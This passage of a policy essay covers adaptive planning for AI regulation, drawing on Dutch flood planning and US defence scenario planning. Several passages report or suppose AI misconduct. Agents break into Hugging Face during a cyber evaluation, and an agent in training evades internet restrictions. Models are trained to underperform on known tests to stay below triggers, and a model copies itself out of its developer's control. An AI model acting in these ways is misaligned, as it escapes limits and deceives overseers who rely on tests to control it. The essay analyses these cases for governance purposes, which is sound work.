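| Only a few companies can build such systems | Freely available models come within six months of the best private ones | Require better protection against theft | Stronger defences for hospitals, banks and power grids |
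| Ministers will use their powers | Ministers hesitate in a rehearsal | Make the powers take effect unless parliament objects | Let an independent regulator act |

Officials could easily leave out the last row, since they work for the ministers in question.

### Dynamic Adaptive Planning

Warren Walker and two colleagues set out the basis of Dynamic Adaptive Planning in 2001. Planners first agree on their goals, constraints and definition of success. They then draft a basic plan and list the conditions it needs to work. They strengthen the plan with actions that can start on the first day, including shaping and hedging actions. Next, they choose signposts, set a trigger for each and write down the response. The government puts the plan into effect and starts monitoring only after these steps are complete.

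Suppose the basic plan is that developers must submit powerful models for testing before release. The government could prepare four kinds of response:

- A defensive action protects the plan without changing it. If developers stop cooperating because they fear leaks, the government tightens its confidentiality rules.
- A corrective action adjusts the plan. If two models that passed the tests cause serious incidents within a year, the government adds new tests.
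- A capitalising action takes advantage of good news. If no model of a certain type fails in three years, the government exempts that type.
- A reassessment starts the planning again. If the most dangerous uses of AI turn out to take place inside companies before release, the government has been testing at the wrong point.

An exemption trigger could make early regulation less risky, because the government would have agreed in advance when to relax the rules. However, relaxing them wouldn't restore research that had already been abandoned.

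### Policy pathways and the Dutch coast

Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat published the Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways method in 2013. Analysts using it first work out each policy's tipping point, the condition at which it stops meeting its goals. They then identify the policies that could take over and link them into pathways.

The result looks like a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends at that policy's tipping point, and the stations mark where the government can change to another line. Decision-makers compare the routes by cost, side effects and the choices each leaves open. They then pick one and set signposts to show when the next change is approaching.

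The Netherlands drains surplus water into the sea through sluices at low tide. As the sea rises, the sluices drain less, until pumps have to remove all the surplus water. The table gives approximate tipping points from Dutch planning, with two steady rates of sea-level rise for illustration.

| Present method | Rise at which it stops being enough | Time at 5 mm a year | Time at 20 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
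| Sluices at IJmuiden | 0.4 m | 80 years | 20 years |
| Sluices in the Afsluitdijk | 0.8 to 1.0 m | 160 to 200 years | 40 to 50 years |
| Sluices at Krammer | 1.5 m | 300 years | 75 years |
| Sluices at Bath | About 2.5 m | 500 years | 125 years |
| Current flood defences and coastal management | At least 3 m | At least 600 years | At least 150 years |

As with the drought threshold for Lake Powell, planners can agree on these tipping points without agreeing on how the climate will change. But to decide when to order pumps for IJmuiden, they need to know roughly how fast the sea is rising. If the pumps took 15 years to plan and build, work would have to start after a rise of about 0.33 metres at the slower rate, but after only 0.1 metres at the faster one.

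The Delta Programme, the Dutch government's long-term plan for flood protection and fresh water, uses this kind of planning. According to its *Adaptive delta management*, officials can adjust the programme's strategies every year and evaluate them systematically every six. The second evaluation began in mid-2023, and Delta Commissioner Co Verdaas presented the results on 7 September 2026. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a summary by the regional water board HHNK, describes how the evaluation sorts choices into those that still hold, those that need adjusting and those for which the country should prepare alternatives.

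Verdaas concluded that the Netherlands couldn't carry on as before. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that he wanted annual spending on water and climate protection to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP, or just over €11 billion, to at least 2 per cent, though even that wouldn't prevent all the damage.

In the evaluation, an official publicly declared the existing course inadequate while much of it could still be changed, which is what an adaptive plan needs. But parts of the programme did not change in time. The Delta Programme's *preferred strategy* for the Southwest Delta describes the region's current strategy as inadequate because it has already reached the tipping points for ecology and water quality.

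Dutch planners may also lack good signposts for the worst cases. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) recommends investigating whether scientists can find meaningful early warnings of major instabilities in the climate system. It also recommends research on how institutions and the public would respond. If a country with long experience of flooding still needs that research, governments can't assume that a warning about AI would arrive in time or that anyone would act on it.

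### Triggers already in use for AI

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". The developer promises to add specified protections if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, might require tighter security, limits on access and live monitoring of its use.

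The wording of these signals is often open to dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a cyber threshold that a model reaches if it gives "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor" looking for and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the help was material, and a company about to release a product has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

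Laws tend to use quantities that are easier to measure than capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while a 2023 American executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both thresholds as proxies for capability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses revenue, and applies some duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

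Computing power is hard to hide on that scale, but it is an imperfect signpost. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, developers would go from the European threshold to the American one in 17 to 20 months. The paper also notes that newer models gained abilities by using more computing power while answering questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. A revenue threshold can miss danger too, since a small company could build a dangerous model before it sold anything.

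President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Other frameworks have survived and allow for revision, but Kolt and colleagues find that these frameworks don't specify what evidence would prompt a change. In their view, this isn't necessarily a defect, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. That is reasonable for ordinary revisions, but in an emergency the government could lose weeks deciding whether the evidence was strong enough.

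### What happened in 2026

Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have firmly committed to halt work or withhold a model if they lack the required safeguards. Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

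Two model releases in April showed that cyber capabilities can trigger a planned response under one company's policy but not under another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High, the second-highest level in its framework. OpenAI then added safeguards and set up a programme to control who could use the model's cyber abilities. Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no cyber threshold. With only ten attempts each, some of the gap could be luck. Anthropic was free to take precautions that its policy didn't require, but outsiders couldn't have predicted them from the policy.

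OpenAI reached its highest level, Critical, a few months later. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development too. On 7 August, the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. Acting before it was sure gave the threshold a safety margin. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the classification on 1 September. It began a limited release two days later and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

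OpenAI's broader training pauses followed incidents. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters later relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

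Anthropic also paused some work after weakening its pledge. In August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Companies will evidently slow down in some circumstances even when competition is fierce. But a government can't easily plan around pauses whose start, scope and end the companies decide for themselves.

### How early a trigger has to be

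A law takes time to pass, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. One measure of progress is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. The testing organisation METR, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The growth during the government's lead time is

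growth = 2^(lead time / doubling time).

For a law that takes 18 months, this gives

2^(18/4) ≈ 23 at a four-month doubling, and

2^(18/7) ≈ 6 at a seven-month doubling.

If AI could complete an eight-hour task when the bill was introduced, then by the time the law took effect, it could complete a task that takes about 180 hours on the faster trend (more than a month of full-time work) or nearly 48 hours on the slower trend (just over a week).

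A government can turn this calculation round to find its trigger. If C is the capability at which the present policy stops being adequate, D is the time it takes to notice a signal, L is the lead time and d is the doubling time, the government has to start acting at

trigger = C / 2^((D + L)/d).

Suppose existing rules stop being adequate when AI can complete tasks of 160 hours, or about a month's work.

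| What the government still has to do | Trigger, four-month doubling | Trigger, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law in 18 months, with no delay in noticing | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| Take three months to notice, then pass the law | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Use powers it already has, within two months | 113 hours | 131 hours |

Passing the law in advance saves time and also makes it easier for ministers to agree on a trigger. A government that still has to legislate needs a trigger almost four times lower on the fast trend than on the slow one, so ministers who disagree about the trend will disagree about when to start. With powers already in place, the two triggers are only about 16 per cent apart, and the same ministers could agree on the lower one with little downside. But they would have to pass the law now and accept the risk that a later government abuses it.

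The calculation rests on assumptions that may be wrong. A system that can work for a month isn't necessarily twenty times as dangerous as one that can work for a day, and progress may not follow a smooth curve. Kolt and colleagues point out that some abilities can appear suddenly even when the inputs to training grow steadily. If a dangerous ability appeared within the two months it takes to use the powers, even the quickest trigger in the table would be too late.

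Recent events fit the short end of the range. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber ability on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, and designated its first Critical model on 1 September, less than seven months later. A legislature that began an 18-month bill on the first date would still have had 11 months to go on the second. The second Dutch evaluation took about three years, enough time for nine four-month doublings, or 512-fold growth. An AI programme could borrow the Delta Programme's maps but would need a much faster schedule.

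### False alarms and indicators that companies can game

If a government sets its triggers to go off early, it will have more false alarms. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous. A test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of safe ones would produce 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones in an average year, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If the government lowered the trigger so that the test caught 99 per cent of dangerous models but flagged 30 per cent of safe ones, 85 per cent of the alarms would be false.

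Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. One remedy is to match the response to the strength of the signal. The government could respond to a first alarm with a second, independent test and a few weeks' delay, and ban only models that fail both tests. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, false alarms would fall from 1.9 a year to 0.19, while correct alarms would fall only from 0.9 to 0.81. In practice, two tests often share weaknesses, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

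A company that knows the trigger can also try to stay below it. It could train a model with slightly less computing power than the legal limit, or train it to do badly on a known test. Dewar and colleagues advise preferring signposts that are hard to fake, which would favour secret tests, records from chip suppliers and reports of real incidents over a company's own scores. Incidents are hard to fake, but by the time one is reported, someone has already been harmed or narrowly escaped harm. A government would therefore need earlier signals as well, even though companies might game them.

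Indicators also become outdated. Kolt and colleagues note that AI progress has made several older tests obsolete, because models now score too well to be told apart. A trigger tied to such a test would eventually fire for almost every new model. The government therefore needs a budget for replacing its indicators as well as monitoring them. Mengesha argues that without steady funding, monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

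### Keeping promises under competition

Competition can undermine even a well-designed trigger. If a company stops, it loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety. Mengesha argues that companies therefore resist precise triggers and prefer vague ones, which leave them more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. Some commitments also depend on what other companies do. Anthropic had already proposed that a developer could lower its required safeguards if another had passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. If several companies adopted that rule, one developer that skipped the safeguards could allow all the others to lower theirs.

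Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to make these promises easier to see and harder to break. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for every crisis relevant to them. A plan would name the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it.

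In one of Mengesha's crisis scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. The developer might plan to shut down its own systems, while a cloud company might plan to wait for the developer's instructions. If the shutdown also cut off the channel for those instructions, the cloud company could wait indefinitely. The authority could spot the conflict by comparing the two filings and have both organisations fix it before they rehearsed the crisis together.

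The registry draws on fields where organisations already prepare joint responses. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents. A developer and a regulator could likewise exchange plans without agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

Mengesha would limit who can see the most sensitive plans and reward good ones with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if their trigger was met and they failed to act. The bonds would have to be large, because a company that expected to lose $2 billion by delaying a release would lose far less by forfeiting $100 million.

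Nobody has yet shown that such a registry would work for AI. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans they had no ability or intention to carry out, that the panel could choose the wrong crises, and that companies could gain too much influence over it. Participation would also be partial, because rival states and companies hide information from one another. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha argues for starting with something this limited because organisations learn to coordinate through practice, and because an imperfect system now would be more useful than a perfect one that came too late.

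If the registry used bonds, someone other than the company would have to decide whether a model had met a trigger, because a company with a large bond at stake would have one more reason to decide that its model had not quite met it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided both whether its own model had met a trigger and which safeguards were sufficient to release it.

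## How the US Defense Department plans for wars it cannot predict

A trigger only helps a government that has a response ready when the trigger is met. Armed forces have this problem on a very large scale, because ships and aircraft take years to design and then serve for decades. The US Defense Department (the "Department of War" since an executive order by President Trump) has to choose most of its equipment before it knows whom it will fight or where. Its planners have tried designing a force around a few official war scenarios, and have also tried buying forces that could cope with many different wars.

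### Two wars at once

For much of the Cold War, the department measured most of its investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) traces this practice to Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961. Officials reasoned that forces built for such a demanding war could handle any smaller one, which they called a "lesser included case". This didn't always work. The M-1 tank was excellent for fighting other tanks in Germany, but it is too heavy for most bridges in the developing world.

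After the Soviet Union collapsed, the department needed another standard. In the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, it chose the ability to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with attacks by Iraq and North Korea as its examples. Planners estimated the forces needed for one such war and roughly doubled that estimate.

| | One regional war | Two at once | Force chosen in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
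| Army divisions | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 10 active |
| Air Force fighter wings | 10 | 20 | 20, including reserves |
| Aircraft carriers | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 12, including one in reserve |

(The extra carriers were for patrols abroad in peacetime, which the two-war sum leaves out.)

The standard made sense without a forecast, because if the United States could fight only one war at a time, an enemy elsewhere could attack during that war. It also helped in budget arguments, since a general facing the loss of a division could reply that without it the country would lose the second war. But the numbers in the first column depended on details such as how much warning the Americans would get, and planners had fixed most of those details in advance.

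### Planning for capabilities

Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, spent much of the 1990s arguing against planning around fixed assumptions. He wanted planners to vary their assumptions, as in RDM, about things such as the warning time, the allies and the enemy's tactics, and find out where a planned force would fail. For example, a force might be able to stop an armoured invasion with two weeks' warning but not with four days', because too few aircraft would have arrived. The department could then store missiles nearby or improve local airfields. In 2002 Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices.

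In its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy review that Congress then required every four years, the department told planners to think more about how an enemy might fight and less about who it would be. The department kept a version of its two-war standard, though. US forces still had to be able to defeat attacks in two regions at about the same time, but they had to be able to win only one of the wars decisively.

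In *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), GAO, Congress's audit office, credited the department with a new strategy but found significant limitations in its assessment of what forces the strategy needed. GAO found a similar gap in the 2006 review. The department had no tools for measuring risk, so it couldn't show that its chosen force was the one best suited to its strategy. By 2010, officials had stopped using regional wars as their main template, and GAO reports that they examined three sets of scenarios, each with several operations at once. Planners can use a list of capabilities to decide what kinds of things to buy, but they still need scenarios to work out how many.

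### From a scenario to a budget

In 2002 the department set up a process called Support for Strategic Analysis to supply those scenarios. During the 1990s, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had each used their own assumptions, which tended to favour the forces they already wanted. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld therefore had no objective way to decide between, say, more ships and more fighters. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) sets out the steps that were supposed to give all four services a common starting point:

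1. Policy officials write a Defense Planning Scenario, which describes a plausible threat, the enemy's capabilities and what the United States wants to achieve.
2. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, writes a concept of operations. This explains how American forces would fight and lists the main units, such as ships and fighter squadrons.
3. The department's cost analysts prepare a Detailed View, with refined numbers and types of units.
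4. Each service runs the war in its own models, works out what forces it needs and asks for the money.

In an invented example, the scenario is that a large country invades a small neighbour in 2030. The Joint Staff decides to defend the neighbour's airfields with eight fighter squadrons, and the cost analysts add the tankers and maintenance crews. The Air Force then models the fight and finds that the squadrons run out of missiles in the second week, so it asks for more in its next budget. The department's guidance didn't treat the forces in any one scenario as a final requirement, because leaders were supposed to balance risks across several threats.

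In practice, a Detailed View took one to two years to build and approve, and was then hard to vary. The cost analysts gave up on these documents in 2012. The services still wanted the detail, so some of it moved into the concepts of operations, which also became slow to produce. The Joint Staff stopped writing those in 2015 and retired all the existing ones in March 2018.

Officials told GAO that the services also used their role in the drafting to get favoured units into the common starting point, and were reluctant to share studies that might put those units at risk. All four services tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take at least four years to fix. When the Air Force did test an assumption, it found that it could reduce risk by keeping its purchases of F-35 fighters steady instead of increasing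 them, and spending the savings on munitions.

The department also had no body that routinely compared forces across the services, the same problem Rumsfeld had originally faced. Its leaders concluded in 2016 that wars and budget cuts, not this process, had caused the big shifts in spending since the Cold War.

The department told GAO that the process had been poorly implemented but wasn't fundamentally unsound. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. All the services have to negotiate and approve an official set of scenarios, and afterwards nobody wants to reopen it, because a new assumption might make somebody's programme look bad. Uncertainties that the negotiators left out then go unexamined. If Popper is right, better management would help only a little, because the agreement that makes a scenario official also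 makes it hard to change. Government bodies would probably bargain over an official AI scenario in the same way, with a security agency pushing to include a stolen model and a labour ministry pushing to include mass unemployment.

### What the department does now

In April 2021 the department created an Analysis Working Group, which can assess any study that supports a decision by department leaders. A February 2022 memo requires analysts to include at least one case based on the common starting point and others that depart from it. They must also offer leaders several options and test what happens if new technology performs better or worse than expected. GAO has marked all three of its 2019 recommendations as implemented, mainly because of these memos, but notes that the 2022 memo doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date.

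The National Defense Strategy has replaced the old four-yearly review, and the administration published the current one on 23 January 2026. Its priorities are defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more and expanding the defence industry. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the department still plans for two conflicts but now expects allies to take on the second. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (McBrien 2026) notes that the strategy has a section on the "simultaneity problem", in which opponents act together. A similar worry lay behind the 1993 standard. Relying on allies, however, requires the department to forecast how much they will spend and whether they will fight.

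The Stimson Center, another think tank, criticizes the strategy for claiming to put the gravest threat first while promising to deal with the lesser ones too. The public version is only an unclassified summary, according to KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy*, so outsiders can't check how the department reconciled the two aims.

### Why Danzig expects prediction to fail

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks the department depends too much on prediction, whether it uses one scenario or many. He makes his case in ten propositions, five on why people keep predicting and keep getting it wrong, and five on how to prepare for wrong predictions.

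His first proposition is that people predict by nature, because reasoning depends on it and uncertainty is unpleasant. In one small study he cites, colostomy patients who knew their condition was permanent were less depressed than those who might recover. His second is that people always want more prediction than anyone can supply. A national security adviser who hears that a country will probably build nuclear weapons will want to know when, how many, and whether they will fit on missiles. Experts often can't answer such questions well. Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics over 15 years, and found few signs that their expertise helped them forecast better than amateurs or simple extrapolation.

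The third proposition is that the Defense Department is especially prone to over-prediction. An official who admits to uncertainty has a weaker claim on the budget, and military officers hate surprises. For forty years, the department's main opponent was slow and unusually predictable, which made detailed forecasts useful.

Fourth, Danzig argues that nobody can forecast national security decades ahead, however good their methods, because technology, economies and politics all change and affect one another. In 2000, for example, a badly designed ballot paper in Palm Beach County, Florida, led about 2,000 people who wanted Al Gore to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake, and Gore lost the state and the presidency as a result. Danzig doubts that Gore would have invaded Iraq, so a forecaster in 1999 would have had to foresee the ballot's layout to foresee the war. The timing of a war is even harder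 to predict. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades, yet bond prices didn't fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914.

Danzig's fifth proposition is that planning across a range of scenarios is good practice but won't prevent predictive failure. He welcomes RAND's computer-generated sets of futures as a way to evaluate strategies. But people still have to devise the strategies, and the set may not include the war that happens.

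Danzig warns readers not to count famous successes, such as Churchill's warnings about Germany, while ignoring the failures. His own evidence partly has the opposite fault, because he lists half a dozen developments since 1990 that American planners missed, including the Soviet collapse and the attacks of September 2001, without counting what they got right. Tetlock's result is stronger because he scored every forecast he collected. Still, Danzig's advice doesn't require most predictions to fail, since one seriously wrong prediction during a tank's twenty years of service can be enough to justify it.

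### Five ways to prepare for error

Danzig's first remedy is to make some decisions much faster and others later. The department had designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, and in Iraq they were vulnerable to roadside bombs. These bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths there from mid-2005 to early 2008. All the main types had appeared by 2005, yet the Pentagon took more than two years, until late 2007, to act on a request for MRAPs, vehicles that could withstand the blasts. Some people objected that MRAPs might tip over, and service leaders hoped the campaigns that needed them would be short. Danzig wants a permanent fast-track process for such emergencies. He also wants to shorten ordinary procurement so that planners don't have to look as far ahead, and to leave some choices, such as software, until late in a project, when planners know more about how the equipment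 will be used.

By 2005 the bombs were already killing soldiers, so nobody needed to predict them. The delay is therefore better evidence of the need for faster decisions than of a failure of foresight.

The second remedy is production that can switch quickly to a new product. Danzig describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. Its scientists kept a general method of production ready and added only the part specific to the virus.

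Third, the department should favour adaptable equipment. Danzig contrasts the F-22, a fighter designed for a narrow mission, with the B-52, a bomber that is "essentially a flying box" and has carried weapons its designers never imagined. Pentagon evaluations score equipment on its performance in specified scenarios and do not count this flexibility.

Detectors for biological attacks have a similar weakness. They look for pathogens on a list, but an attacker can modify a pathogen or make a new one, and officials have responded by lengthening the list. Danzig would look for infected people instead, because any attacker has to make people ill. Health workers could take blood from police officers and firefighters as they came off shift, learn what test results were normal, and watch for many unusual infections at once. Location records from police and fire vehicles would show where the exposure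 had happened. The warning could come days before symptoms, which matters because exposed people typically need drugs within 48 hours.

The fourth remedy is to build more equipment for short-term use. When Danzig wrote, the average American warship had been in service for more than 20 years and the average military aircraft for almost as long. He wanted some equipment, especially unmanned systems, to have a working life closer to a computer's.

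Finally, Danzig argues that the department should pay for diversity and competition. The Army wanted a 40,000-pound MRAP with heavy armour, while the Marine Corps wanted one nearer 16,000 pounds that its helicopters could lift. Commanders in Afghanistan, who needed mobility, might have preferred something in between. With two designs in development, the department had more to choose from. Danzig would have the department start more projects than it could finish, compare them and cancel the worst, though critics would call the cancelled ones waste.

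### Unexamined beliefs and unlimited bills

In a 2006 article in the journal *Survival*, the defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons warned that too much stress on uncertainty can make decisions worse. Leaders still have to choose, and if everyone agrees that the future is unknowable, analysts' estimates lose their authority and leaders can follow what they already believe without defending it. For example, a minister who says that nobody can predict AI and ignores every forecast may still choose to wait because of a private hunch that progress will stall.

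Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, says that scenario planning should be one of the Defense Department's most important tools, but does not defend confident predictions. Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, reports the view of two leading scholars of strategy that people usually get the future of war wrong.

Danzig could reply that he tells officials to keep predicting while they prepare to be wrong. But his remedies leave a lot to judgement. The B-52 is adaptable only where an enemy can't easily shoot down a large, slow aircraft, so anyone who buys one for its flexibility is assuming something about the enemy. A leader who never has to state such assumptions could call almost any favourite project flexible. Fitzsimmons's warning is therefore a good reason to write forecasts down even when a policy isn't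 supposed to depend on them.

A more practical complaint is that nobody can estimate the cost of a force that is ready for everything. Cancian's slides, *Forecasting the World of 2030-2040* (2022), note that defence planners want a single forecast because they have to write budgets, schedule purchases and justify both to Congress. CSIS's *Shaping U.S. Strategy to Meet America's Real-World Needs* says that the four-yearly reviews produced little more than broad goals, often without making clear what resources those goals required.

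Planners can avoid part of this problem by fixing the budget first. A CSIS study (2016) designed a force for each of five strategies under the same spending cap, then tested each strategy against four sets of simultaneous scenarios. Such a comparison shows what each strategy gives up, though not how much Congress should spend. Organisations under a cap may still protect the wrong things. GAO's *Army Planning* (2016) found that the Army, in planning to shrink to 980,000 soldiers, gave priority to combat brigades and cut proportionately more from support units such as transport and military police, which are useful in many kinds of operation.

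Analysts can also put a price on flexibility. Danzig cites a proposal to value it like a stock option, which is worth paying for because it allows a choice later. Suppose an AI regulator could build a laboratory for cyber tests at a cost of 20 million, with another 15 million to convert it if biology turns out to be the bigger danger. A general-purpose laboratory would cost 24 million, plus 3 million to convert. If q is the probability that the regulator will need to convert, the general one is cheaper on average when

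24 + 3q < 20 + 15q,

which means when q is more than one-third. A regulator that thinks conversion is more likely than that can defend the extra 4 million to a finance ministry.

### What the remedies would mean for an AI regulator

Danzig hopes his strategies will help other organisations that invest in equipment and plan for the long term. An AI regulator would buy some equipment, but it would mostly restrict what other people do, and his strategies fit that work less well.

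To decide faster, a regulator could have an emergency procedure alongside its ordinary one, with staff on call and a power like the 60-day freeze on releases described earlier. It could defer other choices by putting a duty to test models into law and leaving the exact tests until a model is nearly ready. But companies can expect reasons and an appeal, which take time, and a hasty order could seriously harm a company that has done nothing wrong. Deferring a decision can also be riskier for a regulator than for the Pentagon. The Pentagon can put off choosing software and still choose later, but if a regulator puts off a decision about a freely downloadable model, thousands of copies may already be in use by the time it decides.

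A regulator could apply agile production by preparing to develop new tests quickly. It would keep secure computers, access agreements and outside specialists ready, and add only the part specific to a new danger, as DARPA's scientists did with vaccines. Sixteen weeks might still be too slow, because on the four-month doubling trend, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 1.9-fold in that time. The regulator would also need the developers' cooperation.

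A regulator that relies on a fixed list of dangers is less able to adapt. Anthropic's scaling policy lacked a cyber threshold, much as a detector's list can lack a pathogen. A regulator could add a general power to inspect any model and order a pause, and could monitor hospitals, banks and power grids for harm from any cause. Such a broad power raises a legal problem that the Air Force doesn't face when it leaves a bomber's purpose vague, because a company can fairly object to a vague law and a government can abuse one. Monitoring also works best when the harm can be treated. Doctors have drugs for many infections, but a regulator may have no way to disable a model that people are running on their own computers.

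Building for the short term could mean two-year licences, tests with expiry dates and laws that lapse unless the legislature renews them. Outdated rules would then lapse without anyone having to repeal them, but good rules might lapse too if the legislature was deadlocked or companies lobbied against renewal. This approach suits the regulator's expertise poorly, because expertise takes years to build and is lost when staff leave.

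The benefit of having diverse options depends on who chooses among them. Suppose three bodies test AI models by different methods, and each catches 70 per cent of dangerous ones. If the methods miss different models at random and any one body can block a release, the chance that a dangerous model gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If the developer can pick a single tester, the chance rises to 30 per cent, or higher if one tester is more lenient than the others and the developer picks it. The Pentagon can limit this problem by cancelling the worst of its competing projects, but a government has no such power over a foreign regulator that attracts companies with weaker requirements.

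Danzig's remedies work best for an organisation that can survive its first surprise. The Army suffered heavy losses while it waited for MRAPs, but it could still learn from those losses and buy the vehicles. A regulator could often respond in a similar way to fraud, faulty medical advice and many cyberattacks. It might not get a second chance if a system escaped human control, or if someone made a biological weapon with help from a model that anyone could copy. It would need safeguards against those dangers beforehand, and it would have to choose them using the kind of prediction that Danzig expects to fail.

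## How other defence and security bodies use foresight

The US Defense Department writes scenarios to plan its ships, squadrons and budgets. Other governments study how the world might change over the next 15 to 30 years without having to base purchases on the results. They usually call this foresight. It feeds into the annual budget in some countries but barely affects decisions in others.

### The Netherlands: four futures and a budget cut

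In March 2008, five Dutch ministries began a two-year study of the armed forces the country would need from 2020 to 2030 and beyond. The finance ministry took part, and a former finance minister, Gerrit Zalm, chaired a panel of outside experts who criticised the work as it progressed. *Knowledge Investment Quote*, a related study by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, gives the brief in English. The team had to formulate options "without constraints" and set out the forces and spending each would need.

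For the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Verkenningen* (2010), or Future Policy Survey, a team wrote 38 questions about the world, the likely demand for Dutch forces and the forces themselves. Research institutes and government bodies answered them in 55 studies. Workshop participants then crossed two uncertainties to produce four scenarios.

| | Countries cooperate | Countries do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
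| States matter most | Multilateral: reformed global institutions work on disputes | Multipolar: power blocs compete and protect their markets |
| Many kinds of actor matter | Network: globalisation continues, with no dominant powers | Fragmentation: globalisation stalls and people put their own identity and safety first |

The ministry claims no predictive value for these scenarios. It expected parts of all four to appear at once in different regions, so the team used them as a set rather than choosing one. It also sketched a wide range of possible armed forces and tested them against the scenarios. The Clingendael Institute's *Strategic Monitor English Summary and Conclusions* (2016), from a Dutch think tank, describes a robust option as a group of measures that works well in all four scenarios and is therefore wise to choose. The Dutch approach was roughly a manual version, with four futures,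 of what the Colorado River planners did by computer with 23,508.

The team then tested its options against "strategic shocks", meaning sudden events that would change the country's security. Clingendael's definition includes events "beyond our powers of imagination". Nobody can test a plan against an event they haven't imagined, but a force that can cope with several imagined shocks may have enough spare capacity for an unimagined one. The team foresaw no threat to the Dutch Caribbean islands, but still considered it important to keep forces there as a deterrent, partly because the balance of influence in the region could shift.

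Four options remained, each with a level of spending. One focused mainly on protecting territory, another on short and forceful interventions, and a third on long stabilisation missions. The fourth was a versatile force. The team made no recommendation because it considered the choice political.

Parliament received the survey in March 2010, about five weeks after the governing coalition collapsed. In 2011 the next government cut defence spending by about €1 billion a year and disbanded the last tank battalions. The Clingendael Institute (2013) then designed another four possible forces, because the cuts and the rising cost of replacing the F-16 fighter had again left the country in need of a "vision".

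In 2024, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the Netherlands decided to form a tank battalion again. Tanks are most useful in a world like Multipolar, so the survey had covered a future in which the country would want them. Scrapping the tanks may still have been a reasonable gamble in a financial crisis, since allies had some. But politicians took it under pressure to save money, a year after receiving a set of options designed to help them choose.

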